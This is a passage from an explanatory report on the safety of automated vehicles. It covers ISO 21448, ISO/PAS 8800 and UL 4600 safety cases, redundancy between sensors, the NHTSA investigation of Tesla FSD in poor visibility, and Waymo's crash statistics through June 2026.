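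ISO 21448 gives little help with setting performance targets for parts of a system. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that the standard uses such targets without defining them. It also finds that earlier research had not examined whether a system that meets a target in one condition also meets it in another, so developers would be wise to set a separate target for low sun.

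The right limit may also depend on the traffic situation. Glare that is acceptable on an empty motorway may be unacceptable outside a school. *When and How Severely* (2026) applies ISO 21448 to a driving model of the vision-language-action type described earlier. It found that a single limit on sensor noise was too cautious for four of its six scenarios, so it proposes separate limits for each scenario and a cap on how often noise leads to severe errors.

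Clause 11 covers scenarios that nobody has identified yet. Developers explore real roads and run long fleet tests to find new hazards and estimate the remaining risk. A test drive past the glass building might reveal the reflection problem, but a simulator is much less likely to. Borg and colleagues point out that their simulated scenes contained only what they had put there.

Road testing is slow, and Betschinske and colleagues found no general agreement on how much is enough. They also reviewed ways to reduce the amount needed and concluded that none could fully replace road testing. A later section on crash rates covers the distances involved.

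Under clause 12, developers review the evidence and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which leads to a recommendation on whether to release the system. The next section explains how such arguments work. For such an argument, Borg and colleagues needed 34 items for SMIRK's network alone, even though SMIRK operates in very simple surroundings, and they warn that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

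Clause 13 requires monitoring after release. ISO added this clause in 2022, when the standard replaced a 2019 specification. If the driverless cars often brake late on west-facing streets in the evening, the company should notice the pattern, work out whether its risk estimate was too optimistic, and fix the problem. Cars can record late braking fairly easily, but a car that drives close past a pedestrian without detecting anyone may record nothing unusual.

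### Machine learning and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO names machine learning as a particular concern in ISO 21448, whose scope includes the insufficiencies of AI algorithms. Developers must therefore analyse and test a trained network as a possible source of harm. But Borg and colleagues note that under the standard, developers must decide for themselves what evidence is sufficient. They used a separate method from the University of York for the details of data, training and testing.

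ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS), in December 2024 to help fill this gap. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that it supplements the two older standards and covers the whole life of an AI component. Developers derive safety requirements for the component and link each one to requirements for the data. They then test the component alone and in the vehicle, monitor it in use, and approve it again after any change.

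In the low-sun example, the developers might require the network to detect a certain share of pedestrians when the sun is within 20 degrees of the camera's line of sight. The matching data requirement would specify how many low-sun images they need, showing children and adults at different distances. If the network later fails in low sun, they can trace the failure to the data. If they retrain it, they have to check that it hasn't become worse at noon.

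Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that decides whether a car is still in its operational design domain. The network must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. The second limit is much stricter, because even a small error rate per image produces many mistakes in a machine that runs for hours. A network that makes five decisions a second makes 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy alone would allow 1,800 mistakes.

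ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), concentrates on machine learning but doesn't go into the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, so it doesn't settle how to show that a particular kind of network is safe. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026 and has since registered a project for a series of standards that can add requirements for individual methods.

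ISO is also developing a second edition of ISO 21448. Work began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO's entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows that the project reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The listed scope is unchanged from 2022 and covers only road vehicles, so makers of household robots can use the method, but the standard does not cover their products.

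### Hazards nobody has listed

The main criticism of ISO 21448 is that nobody can list everything that might happen on a public road. Koopman and Widen argue that the standard still assumes developers can find and fix enough hazards before release to make the risk acceptable. They doubt this is possible if the hazards are "heavy-tailed", meaning that there are a great many and each is very rare.

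If a car had ten hazards that each arose once in 100,000 kilometres, together they would arise once in 10,000 kilometres. A fleet of these cars that drove 10 million kilometres a year would probably meet all ten within a few weeks, and its developers could fix them. If the car instead had 10,000 hazards that each arose once in 100 million kilometres, the combined rate would be the same, but the fleet would meet about 1,000 hazards a year, nearly all of them new. Even if the developers fixed each one immediately, the rate would fall by only about a tenth in the first year.

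Testing cannot show that area 3, the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, is empty. A long test without surprises suggests that the remaining hazards are rare on the roads tested, but a new city, a new season or a software update may bring others.

Defenders of the method can reply that it doesn't depend on a complete list of hazards. Clause 8 lets developers restrict the car's operation, and clause 13 requires them to keep looking for hazards after release. A single restriction can cover many hazards. If the car doesn't drive at sunset, for example, its developers don't need to know every way in which the setting sun could confuse the camera.

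This reply works well for low sun, because the car can calculate when the restriction applies, but less well when the car must recognise an unfamiliar situation. Koopman and Widen suggest that a network trained on too few people in yellow clothing might fail to recognise a construction worker directing traffic, or even to recognise the worker as a person. Such a network may give no sign that anything is wrong. SMIRK's second network did flag many images of its construction worker as unfamiliar, but SMIRK then treated the worker as something it need not brake for.

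Monitoring has a different weakness, because the public is exposed to a hazard until the company discovers it. The heavy-tailed example suggests that this could take years for a small fleet. A lower top speed reduces the risk in the meantime, even from hazards that nobody has listed.

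## UL 4600: the written argument that a vehicle is safe

By the end of the ISO 21448 process, developers have test results, hazard lists and design changes, and they have to explain why these show that the vehicle is safe. Many do so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) note in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* that other industries used such arguments first, often after a disaster. UL 4600, a standard from the US organisation Underwriters Laboratories, sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle has to cover.

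### A small safety case

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) builds safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim asserts something about the system, evidence consists of facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim.

Suppose a driverless taxi carries passengers at up to 40 km/h on dry city streets in daylight, and its developers want to claim that it is acceptably safe for pedestrians. No single test can show this, so they break the claim into smaller ones. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) gives two examples: the vehicle manoeuvres around detected pedestrians, and it stops if it can't. Both cover only pedestrians the vehicle has detected, so the developers also need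 a claim that it detects pedestrians.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects any pedestrian in plain view from at least 25 metres away | 3,000 staged crossings without a miss | All the dummies were the size of adults |
| It steers around a pedestrian detected at that distance, or stops in time | Tests in which it stopped within 16 metres from 40 km/h | The test cars had new tyres |
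| It carries passengers only on dry streets in daylight | Tests of its rain sensor and weather service | Rain may start during a trip |

If real crossings resemble the staged ones, then after 3,000 crossings without a miss the developers can be 95% confident that the car misses fewer than about 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The first sub-claim covers "any pedestrian", which is more than this result supports, so the developers should reword it. The doubt about the dummies is more serious, because resolving it requires tests with child-sized dummies, not another 3,000 crossings with adult ones.

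Bloomfield and colleagues call this an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. For example, a recording in which the car does not detect a man in plain view until he is 10 metres away would rebut the first sub-claim as worded.

The doubt about rain affects the other two rows. With the wet-road braking used earlier (3 m/s²), the taxi needs 26 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so detecting someone at 25 metres is slightly too late.

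Bloomfield and colleagues also use side claims, which justify the step from the sub-claims to the claim above them. Here the side claim would be that a taxi that satisfies the sub-claims in all three rows is acceptably safe for pedestrians. But all three sub-claims could be true and a child could still run out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, much as the girl in Santa Monica did. The developers therefore need another sub-claim about how fast the taxi passes places where somebody may be hidden.

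### Prompts instead of pass marks

UL published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020 and the second in March 2022. The third, from March 2023, added trucks and is still the latest. Koopman, who helped write the standard, said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We’re not standardizing the product".

UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case should address, called prompt elements. The standard classes each one as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or a pitfall (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). One highly recommended element is to add up the risks across the whole vehicle, since many small risks that look acceptable separately may be unacceptable together.

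The standard lists many situations that developers might otherwise forget. UL (2023) describes a car parking in a farm field among cows and hay bales, and a fire scene where a crowd fills the street and injured people are calling driverless taxis to take them to hospital. The vehicle doesn't have to cope with all of these, but its developers have to argue that the risk is acceptable. UL also warns that its lists are incomplete and that covering them may not be enough.

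The requirements for perception follow the same approach. Hoss and colleagues found that a draft of the standard required developers to report, at a minimum, how often perception misses objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. The draft set no maximum for either rate and prescribed no test. SMIRK's developers, who allowed their system to miss up to 7% of nearby pedestrians, would have to justify that figure themselves.

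Developers must also consider errors in training data, test data and simulations. If the taxi's developers add a million simulated crossings to their 3,000 staged ones, they must argue that the simulator reproduces whatever makes real pedestrians hard to detect. This is difficult because real sensors interact with their surroundings in complex ways. Hoss and colleagues therefore consider real-world tests essential for perception.

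Work done under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can serve as evidence in the same safety case. ISO also has a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, on designing and testing automated driving systems. Favarò and colleagues quote a draft of the specification that called for explicit acceptance criteria for each known source of harm. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) presents UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 as complements to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which it describes as insufficient on their own for Levels 3 to 5.

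### Snow outside the operational design domain

Developers can exclude a difficult condition from the operational design domain, but they must then argue that the exclusion doesn't create unacceptable risk. UL's main example is snow. A developer can keep a car from starting a trip when snow is forecast, but the car may still encounter unforecast snow while carrying a passenger.

In UL's example, the developers argue that the car can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. Stopping there is dangerous, so they also have to show that such snow is rare enough in that location for the added risk to be acceptable.

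The second argument may work in one city and fail in another. If 200 cars are on the road each time unforecast snow falls, they make up to 200 emergency stops in traffic lanes per year in a city where this happens once a year, and up to 2,000 where it happens ten times. All 200 may also stop within the same hour and block the streets that ambulances need. Koopman and Widen describe several mass strandings of robotaxis, including one attributed to a concert that overloaded the mobile phone network.

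By the same logic, the maker of a household robot could exclude wet floors only if its safety argument also covered what the robot will do when someone spills a glass of water.

### Human supervision and acceptable risk

Under UL 4600, developers cannot cite a human driver, safety supervisor or remote operator as a reason the driving is safe. If a car is supposed to give its driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control, the standard covers whether it does, but not whether ten seconds is enough for a person to take over.

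Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help understanding an unusual scene. In *Independent Audits of Waymo’s Safety Case and Remote Assistance Programs*, Waymo (2025) says the car stays in control throughout and doesn't rely solely on the staff's answers. A safety case that relied on those staff to notice a pedestrian the car had missed would have to justify that reliance outside UL 4600.

UL also leaves society to decide how much risk is acceptable. But Koopman and Widen point out that the standard defines a vehicle as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". The developer therefore chooses the limit until a government sets one.

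### Feedback from the road

UL 4600 requires developers to keep testing their safety case after release, using safety performance indicators. Each indicator is linked to a claim in the safety case and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to investigate.

For the taxi, engineers could replay recordings and count how often the car failed to detect a pedestrian in plain view until they were less than 25 metres away. They might set the limit at 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the figure rises to 3 in 1,000 after a software update, the detection claim no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt.

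This is a leading indicator because it can give a warning before any harm occurs. Lagging indicators, such as collision counts, show that a claim was false only after something has gone wrong. Ratiu and colleagues note that the standard doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. They suggest that a developer could respond to a warning by lowering speeds, closing some areas to the cars or taking the fleet off the road.

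An indicator can also miss the problem it is meant to detect, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may have nothing to record. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by counting accidents that no earlier indicator had warned of, though that count improves the safety case only after an accident.

Koopman and Widen consider UL 4600 better suited than ISO 21448 to the long list of very rare hazards described earlier, because UL 4600 allows for substantial uncertainty about risk when a vehicle is first released.

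### How Waymo and Aurora use safety cases

Waymo's top-level claim is that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Favarò and colleagues, who work for the company, divide hazards into three kinds. Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from the driving, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running a taxi service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

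Waymo then sets acceptance criteria for each kind. It sorts the criteria for driving behaviour by how severe the harm could be, whether the car or someone else starts the conflict, and whether the car's systems are working normally. It also has separate criteria for obeying traffic law, avoiding conflicts, and avoiding collisions once a conflict has begun. Some criteria apply to single events and others to overall rates, because a car with a good average can still respond terribly to a particular situation.

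These categories help explain the Santa Monica dispute, in which Waymo's comparison with an attentive human concerned collision avoidance and Koopman's objection to the approach speed concerned conflict avoidance. Favarò and colleagues recognise both and mention limiting speed near hidden areas as a possible safeguard. But they describe a method without giving Waymo's targets or results, so readers can't tell what speed the company considers acceptable outside a school.

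Before a new deployment, Waymo reviews whether the system is ready for that place and use. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out guidelines for this decision. Waymo's summary (2025) describes twelve readiness criteria, each of which also contributes to the safety case. Missing a target delays approval. According to the 2023 paper, though, it will take years of driving to reach high confidence from lagging indicators such as collision counts.

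Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, also refers to UL 4600 in its *Safety Case 101*, according to UL Standards & Engagement. Aurora divides its top claim into five claims: its vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and the company is trustworthy. The last claim requires evidence about Aurora's management as well as its trucks.

### What the law requires

US federal law does not require companies to follow ISO 21448 or UL 4600. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles* says that companies follow UL 4600 voluntarily and that no mandatory federal rules apply specifically to automated vehicles, although some states have their own requirements. Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA can act if a vehicle violates federal safety standards, which mostly concern conventional features, or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. NHTSA usually identifies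 such a defect from a pattern of incidents, after the vehicle is already on the road.

Several US proposals would give safety cases a larger role. In 2021, Waymo suggested that manufacturers certify their own safety cases as a first step towards regulation. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review participants' safety processes. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case.

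The United Nations and the European Union already require manufacturers to satisfy an outside body before they can sell certain automated vehicles. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, is much more specific than UL 4600. As Hoss and colleagues describe the original version, a manufacturer must show a technical service that its system complies, and the service tests whether the car detects pedestrians near the edges of its required field of view.

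EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document their safety concept and have their safety management audited. The documentation and audit together cover much of what a safety case contains. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that both regulations treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. It also finds them unclear about which harms count, beyond those in accident statistics.

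In January 2026, a UN working group agreed on a draft regulation for a wider range of automated vehicles that calls for a safety case. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This benchmark is closer to Koopman's careful driver than to the average driver in most crash statistics. The Act leaves it to later regulations to specify what developers must submit.

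### Self-assessment, bias and secrecy

Critics of safety cases object that developers assess their own work. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor can come from within the company, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors. The assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and that its claims can be traced to evidence, while experts on the development team assess the technical substance.

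Waymo hired the testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed policies and interviewed staff, and Waymo reports that the programme met an industry guide and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for safety cases. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows a sound process, but that process can still produce a safety case containing a false claim.

Safety researcher Nancy Leveson has also warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Favarò and colleagues reply that Waymo builds safety into development from the start and decided how to judge the credibility of its safety case before writing it. They also hope that publishing the method will reduce suspicion that the case includes only favourable evidence. That seems too hopeful, because readers who see only the method can't check whether unfavourable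 results were left out.

Defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, offer better protection. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case that tries to show a claim is false. A company could have the counter-case written by people whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch date. Performance indicators also help if the company chooses the thresholds before it sees the results.

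Outsiders can rarely judge how well any of this works, since UL 4600 doesn't require developers to publish their safety cases. Even the assessor's report covers only how far the developer has met the standard's requirements, not the contents of the case. Developers may reasonably want to keep their designs and software secret, but they could publish the values of their performance indicators without revealing either. Ratiu and colleagues list building public trust as one possible use for these figures.

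### Safety as several constraints

Koopman and Widen also object to treating safety as a single total. In conventional risk analysis, engineers multiply the probability of each loss by its severity, add the results, and compare the total with a limit. A developer can then offset a new danger to one group by reducing danger to another.

An automated fleet could make roads more dangerous for pedestrians even if it halved total road deaths. For example, if human drivers would have killed 100 people, 20 of them pedestrians, a fleet that halved total deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths would kill 50 people, 40 of them pedestrians.

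Koopman and Widen therefore propose that a system is acceptable only if its safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. One constraint would usually limit total risk. Others could limit the risk to particular groups, require the vehicle to obey traffic law or prohibit it from blocking emergency services. Koopman and Widen would also remove the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, because a driverless car must respond acceptably even when it unexpectedly leaves its operational design domain (ODD).

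US regulators already look beyond the total in some cases. Koopman and Widen cite a recall of driving software that let vehicles roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. They argue that people would probably consider it unreasonable to automate a traffic violation even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions.

They acknowledge that a constraint may exclude a design that would reduce total harm. Someone also has to decide which constraints matter and whose objections count. A household robot that prevented ten serious falls among older people for every toddler it scalded might reduce total harm, but many parents would refuse to have it in the house.

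## Backups when perception is wrong or blind

A developer has less to prove about perception if a backup will stop the car when the main network misses a pedestrian. Most driverless cars have such backups, so they don't depend on learned perception alone. A backup's value depends mainly on the information it receives. If it takes its object list from the main network, it will repeat that network's mistakes.

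### Cameras, radar and lidar

Many developers combine sensors that work on different physical principles.

| Sensor | What it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Captures colour, text and fine detail, including traffic lights and gestures | Glare, darkness, fog and dust; a single camera doesn't measure distance directly |
| Radar | Measures distance and closing speed from radio echoes, even through fog and dust | Gives coarse outlines; echoes from bridges and signs can resemble obstacles |
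| Lidar | Measures distance and shape by day or night | Fog, heavy rain and dust scatter its light; it can't tell a red signal from a green one |

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar or lidar. That is broadly right for radar, but lidar also uses light and loses range in thick fog.

Software that uses two sensors needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose a camera and a radar make independent errors, and each misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and falsely reports one on 1 in 1,000 stretches of empty road. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 1 obstacle in 1,000,000 but brakes unnecessarily on about 2 empty stretches in 1,000. If it brakes only when both report one, it brakes unnecessarily on only 1 empty stretch in 1,000,000 but misses about 2 obstacles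 in 1,000. A second sensor therefore prevents collisions only if the developer accepts more unnecessary braking.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave a version of this problem as the reason for dropping radar. According to Jalopnik, he said cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. This is a reasonable objection to a poor radar. But Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) recounts messages, published by the site's editor, in which Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He added that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek disputes this and says high-resolution radar is now common.

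Ghost braking may also be less harmful than the objection implies. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). But that finding covers only the braking those cars did, and a car that responded to every radar echo might brake far more often.

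### When both channels fail together

The figure of 1 in 1,000,000 holds only if the two channels fail independently. If p₁ and p₂ are their separate miss rates and c is the share of cases in which a common cause defeats both, the chance that both miss is roughly

P ≈ c + p₁·p₂.

If two channels each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 independently (p₁ and p₂), and a shared cause makes both miss another 1 in 10,000 (c), the probability P that both miss an obstacle is 101 in 1,000,000. That is about a hundred times higher than it would be without the shared cause. Halving each channel's own misses would barely change P, because the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it. Adding a third sensor that misses 1 obstacle in 10, but that the shared cause doesn't affect, would cut P to about 1 in 100,000.

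The common cause doesn't have to blind both channels completely. Suppose fog covers 1% of the obstacles a car meets, and a camera and a lidar each miss 1 in 10 of those in fog but none in clear air. Each then misses 1 in 1,000 overall. Both miss the same obstacle in 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 of cases, which is again 1 in 10,000.

Shared training data, like fog, can make two perception channels fail together. If developers train a camera network and a lidar network on the same recorded drives, and those drives include no one in a wheelchair, both networks may miss a wheelchair user even though their sensors work differently. Channels may also fail together because they share a computer or power supply, or because mud on the bumper covers both sensors.

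To find these links, developers have to test the channels together and count the cases in which both miss. Testing each channel separately and multiplying the miss rates won't reveal them. To be 95% confident that joint misses are rarer than 1 in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 varied trials with no joint miss. For 1 in 1,000,000, they need about 3 million.

### Geometric checks and vetoes

Adding a geometric check is one way to avoid shared training data, because the check uses none. It estimates the road surface from lidar or radar distances and marks anything that sticks up from it in the car's path. If the main network discards its detection of a person in an inflatable dinosaur costume, the check still registers an object two metres tall and can stop the car.

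The check can miss low or thin objects. A lidar whose beams are 0.2 degrees apart leaves vertical gaps of 17 centimetres at 50 metres, so a person lying on the road may return only a line or two of points. Steam and plastic bags also return points. Developers can make the check discard small clusters so that the car doesn't brake for steam or bags, but it may then discard the person too.

A geometric check also can't anticipate much. It treats a child at the kerb the same as a post, since neither is in the car's path yet.

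Another backup is a separate checker that tests each path the main software proposes against a short set of rules (RSS is one candidate). If the path breaks a rule, the checker vetoes it and the car follows a stopping path prepared in advance. Engineers can verify a short set of rules far more thoroughly than a large network. The checker also suits end-to-end systems, because it needs only the path from them.

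Like the RSS switch described earlier, the checker needs its own sensor data to protect against a vehicle that perception has missed. It can also be too strict, for example by blocking every path past a badly parked van, which tempts developers to loosen the rules.

### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is simpler still. It measures the distance and closing speed of whatever is ahead and applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. Jalopnik notes that the United States will require it on light vehicles from 2029. The braking system can serve as an independent backup in a self-driving car if it has its own sensor and computer.

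Designers make emergency braking wait until late, because braking earlier would often mean braking for nothing. The delay matters more at high speed. With the same 0.5-second reaction time and 6 m/s² braking as before, a system that acts one second before impact slows a car from 50 km/h to about 38 km/h, but from 100 km/h only to about 89 km/h. Emergency braking therefore does much more for a pedestrian on a city street than for a driver approaching a stationary queue on a motorway.

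### Stopping when the car can't continue

A driverless car that can't continue has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being stopped at the roadside. This may happen because a part breaks, a sensor is blinded or the car leaves its operational design domain. The car pulls off the road if it can and otherwise stops in its lane.

To stop safely after a failure, an automated car needs brakes, steering and power that still work, and usually some perception as well. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² from 108 km/h takes 10 seconds and 150 metres. A car that has lost all its forward sensors must cover that distance using only what it last detected.

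Stopping can also create a new danger. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two Teslas that came to a complete stop on freeways before the impacts. Both were using driver assistance, and neither stop was necessarily a safety manoeuvre, but a stationary car on a freeway is in danger whatever the reason. (Stopping can be unsafe in a kitchen too, for instance if a robot is holding a pan over a flame.)

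The manoeuvre begins only if something detects the problem. A dead camera is easy to detect because it sends no images. A camera facing low sun keeps sending images, so software has to work out whether they are still good enough, which engineers call degradation detection. This is easier with a second type of sensor to check the cameras against, which a car with only cameras lacks. If radar detects a lorry 80 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, the software can treat the disagreement as a warning.

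### The Tesla investigation

The best public evidence on detecting degraded perception comes from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout and is the main backup. Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that during the switch, Tesla added a function to detect when the cameras' view had become inadequate and alert the driver.

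NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility, including one in November 2023 in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The agency first planned to examine how well FSD itself performs in such conditions (*Information Request ID PE24031-01*, 2024). The narrower defect now alleged is that the detection function fails to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately.

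On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step required before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the function either did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

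A late alert is of little use. A driver who takes 2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 102 metres to stop from 90 km/h. To stop short of a stationary car hidden in dust, this driver needs the alert just over 4 seconds before the Tesla would reach the car. With one second's warning, the Tesla would hit the car before the driver touched the brake.

Besides its cameras, the detection function probably shares a reliance on training data with the system it monitors. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asks for the size of the function's training and test datasets and the number of examples with fog, glare or dust. This implies that Tesla trained the function on data, so it can have functional insufficiencies of its own. NHTSA also asks whether efforts to reduce false braking led to more missed hazards, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded"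 alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

Tesla maintains that cameras are enough. Jalopnik quotes Musk's argument that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cars should be able to drive with cameras and neural networks. But people can usually tell when glare or fog is blocking their view, and they can slow down. Whether Tesla's system can do the same is in dispute.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said a technique called "direct photon counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The technique may well help with glare, but no processing can recover light that dust or fog has blocked before it reaches the lens. Tesla started work on an update to the detection function on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. NHTSA writes that, by Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

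Much of Tesla's evidence is confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that one of the company's replies is entirely confidential. Tesla has also given the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", of which only the title is public. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss. NHTSA says only that it appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

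NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of its 24 requests, including the one about this document (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). It was also examining six more recent incidents. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have sought a recall or closed the case.

The nine crashes, among 3.2 million vehicles, show that a camera system can fail to detect that it is nearly blind. A driverless car that relied on cameras alone would have nobody on board to compensate. The crashes don't give a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far the cars drove on FSD in fog or glare. The true number of crashes may also be higher, since NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. The crashes also don't show how a driverless car would perform, because an attentive driver might have prevented some of them.

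### Unseen obstacles and misread meanings

Radar would probably have helped in some of these crashes, because it can detect a vehicle hidden by dust. But none of the geometric backups helps much when a car detects everything around it and misinterprets what it has detected.

When a road crew closes a lane with widely spaced cones, there may be nothing in the lane to hit until the car reaches the crew. Lidar and radar correctly detect free space, and a checker that tests only distances will approve a path between the cones. Waymo has recalled cars over construction zones and flooded roads, where a path can similarly be clear of obstacles but unsafe to drive.

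FSD has also had trouble interpreting what it sees. In a separate investigation of cars that ran red lights or drove against the direction of traffic, NHTSA counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Radar can't detect that a light is red. It may detect a car crossing the junction, and emergency braking could reduce the force of the collision, but by then the misreading has already endangered both cars.

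A detailed map can supply some of the missing meaning, such as which signal controls which lane, but it won't show a lane closure that began an hour ago unless somebody has updated it.

Remote assistance can cover such cases. Staff receive images from the car, and a person can often tell at a glance that a lane is closed. But the car has to slow down or stop while it waits, since at 50 km/h it would travel about 140 metres in the ten seconds a reply might take. The car also has to send a request to get help, and if its network labels the closed lane as open with high confidence, it may drive in without sending one.

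## What crash rates show

Crash rates measure the combined effect of perception, backups and remote staff on how often a driverless car hurts somebody. Waymo has published the largest record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison includes crashes that other people caused. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes.

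| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo crashes against expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 182 against 1,023 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 against 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 against 58 | 95% fewer |

The figure for all injuries is based on enough crashes that chance has little effect on it. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, a count of 182 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 156 to 210 for the long-run average, or 79% to 85% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

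The serious-injury figure is based on only three crashes, apparently one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. The same calculation gives a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, compared with the 58 expected, or 85% to 99% fewer. The 95% figure is therefore imprecise, though even an 85% reduction would be large.

An earlier edition of Waymo's figures reported 92% fewer serious crashes than expected, a reduction of 35, which also implies a count of three against about 38 expected. The count in the later edition may still rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after it obtains the police report and marks crashes without a report "unknown". If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%.

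The reduction also depends on the type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where the benchmark predicts 404, and they had 7 with pedestrians compared with a predicted 93. But they had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes compared with a predicted 169, only 48% fewer. A car that constantly monitors traffic and obeys signals can avoid most junction collisions, but it is less able to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind.

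### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts from police crash reports and state mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where its driverless cars have covered few miles. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides freeway benchmarks for Waymo to use later, but the 82% currently applies only to ordinary streets.

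The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A Waymo car that hits somebody else's car adds one crashed vehicle to Waymo's total, so the fair comparison for Waymo's rate is the 3.3 figure.

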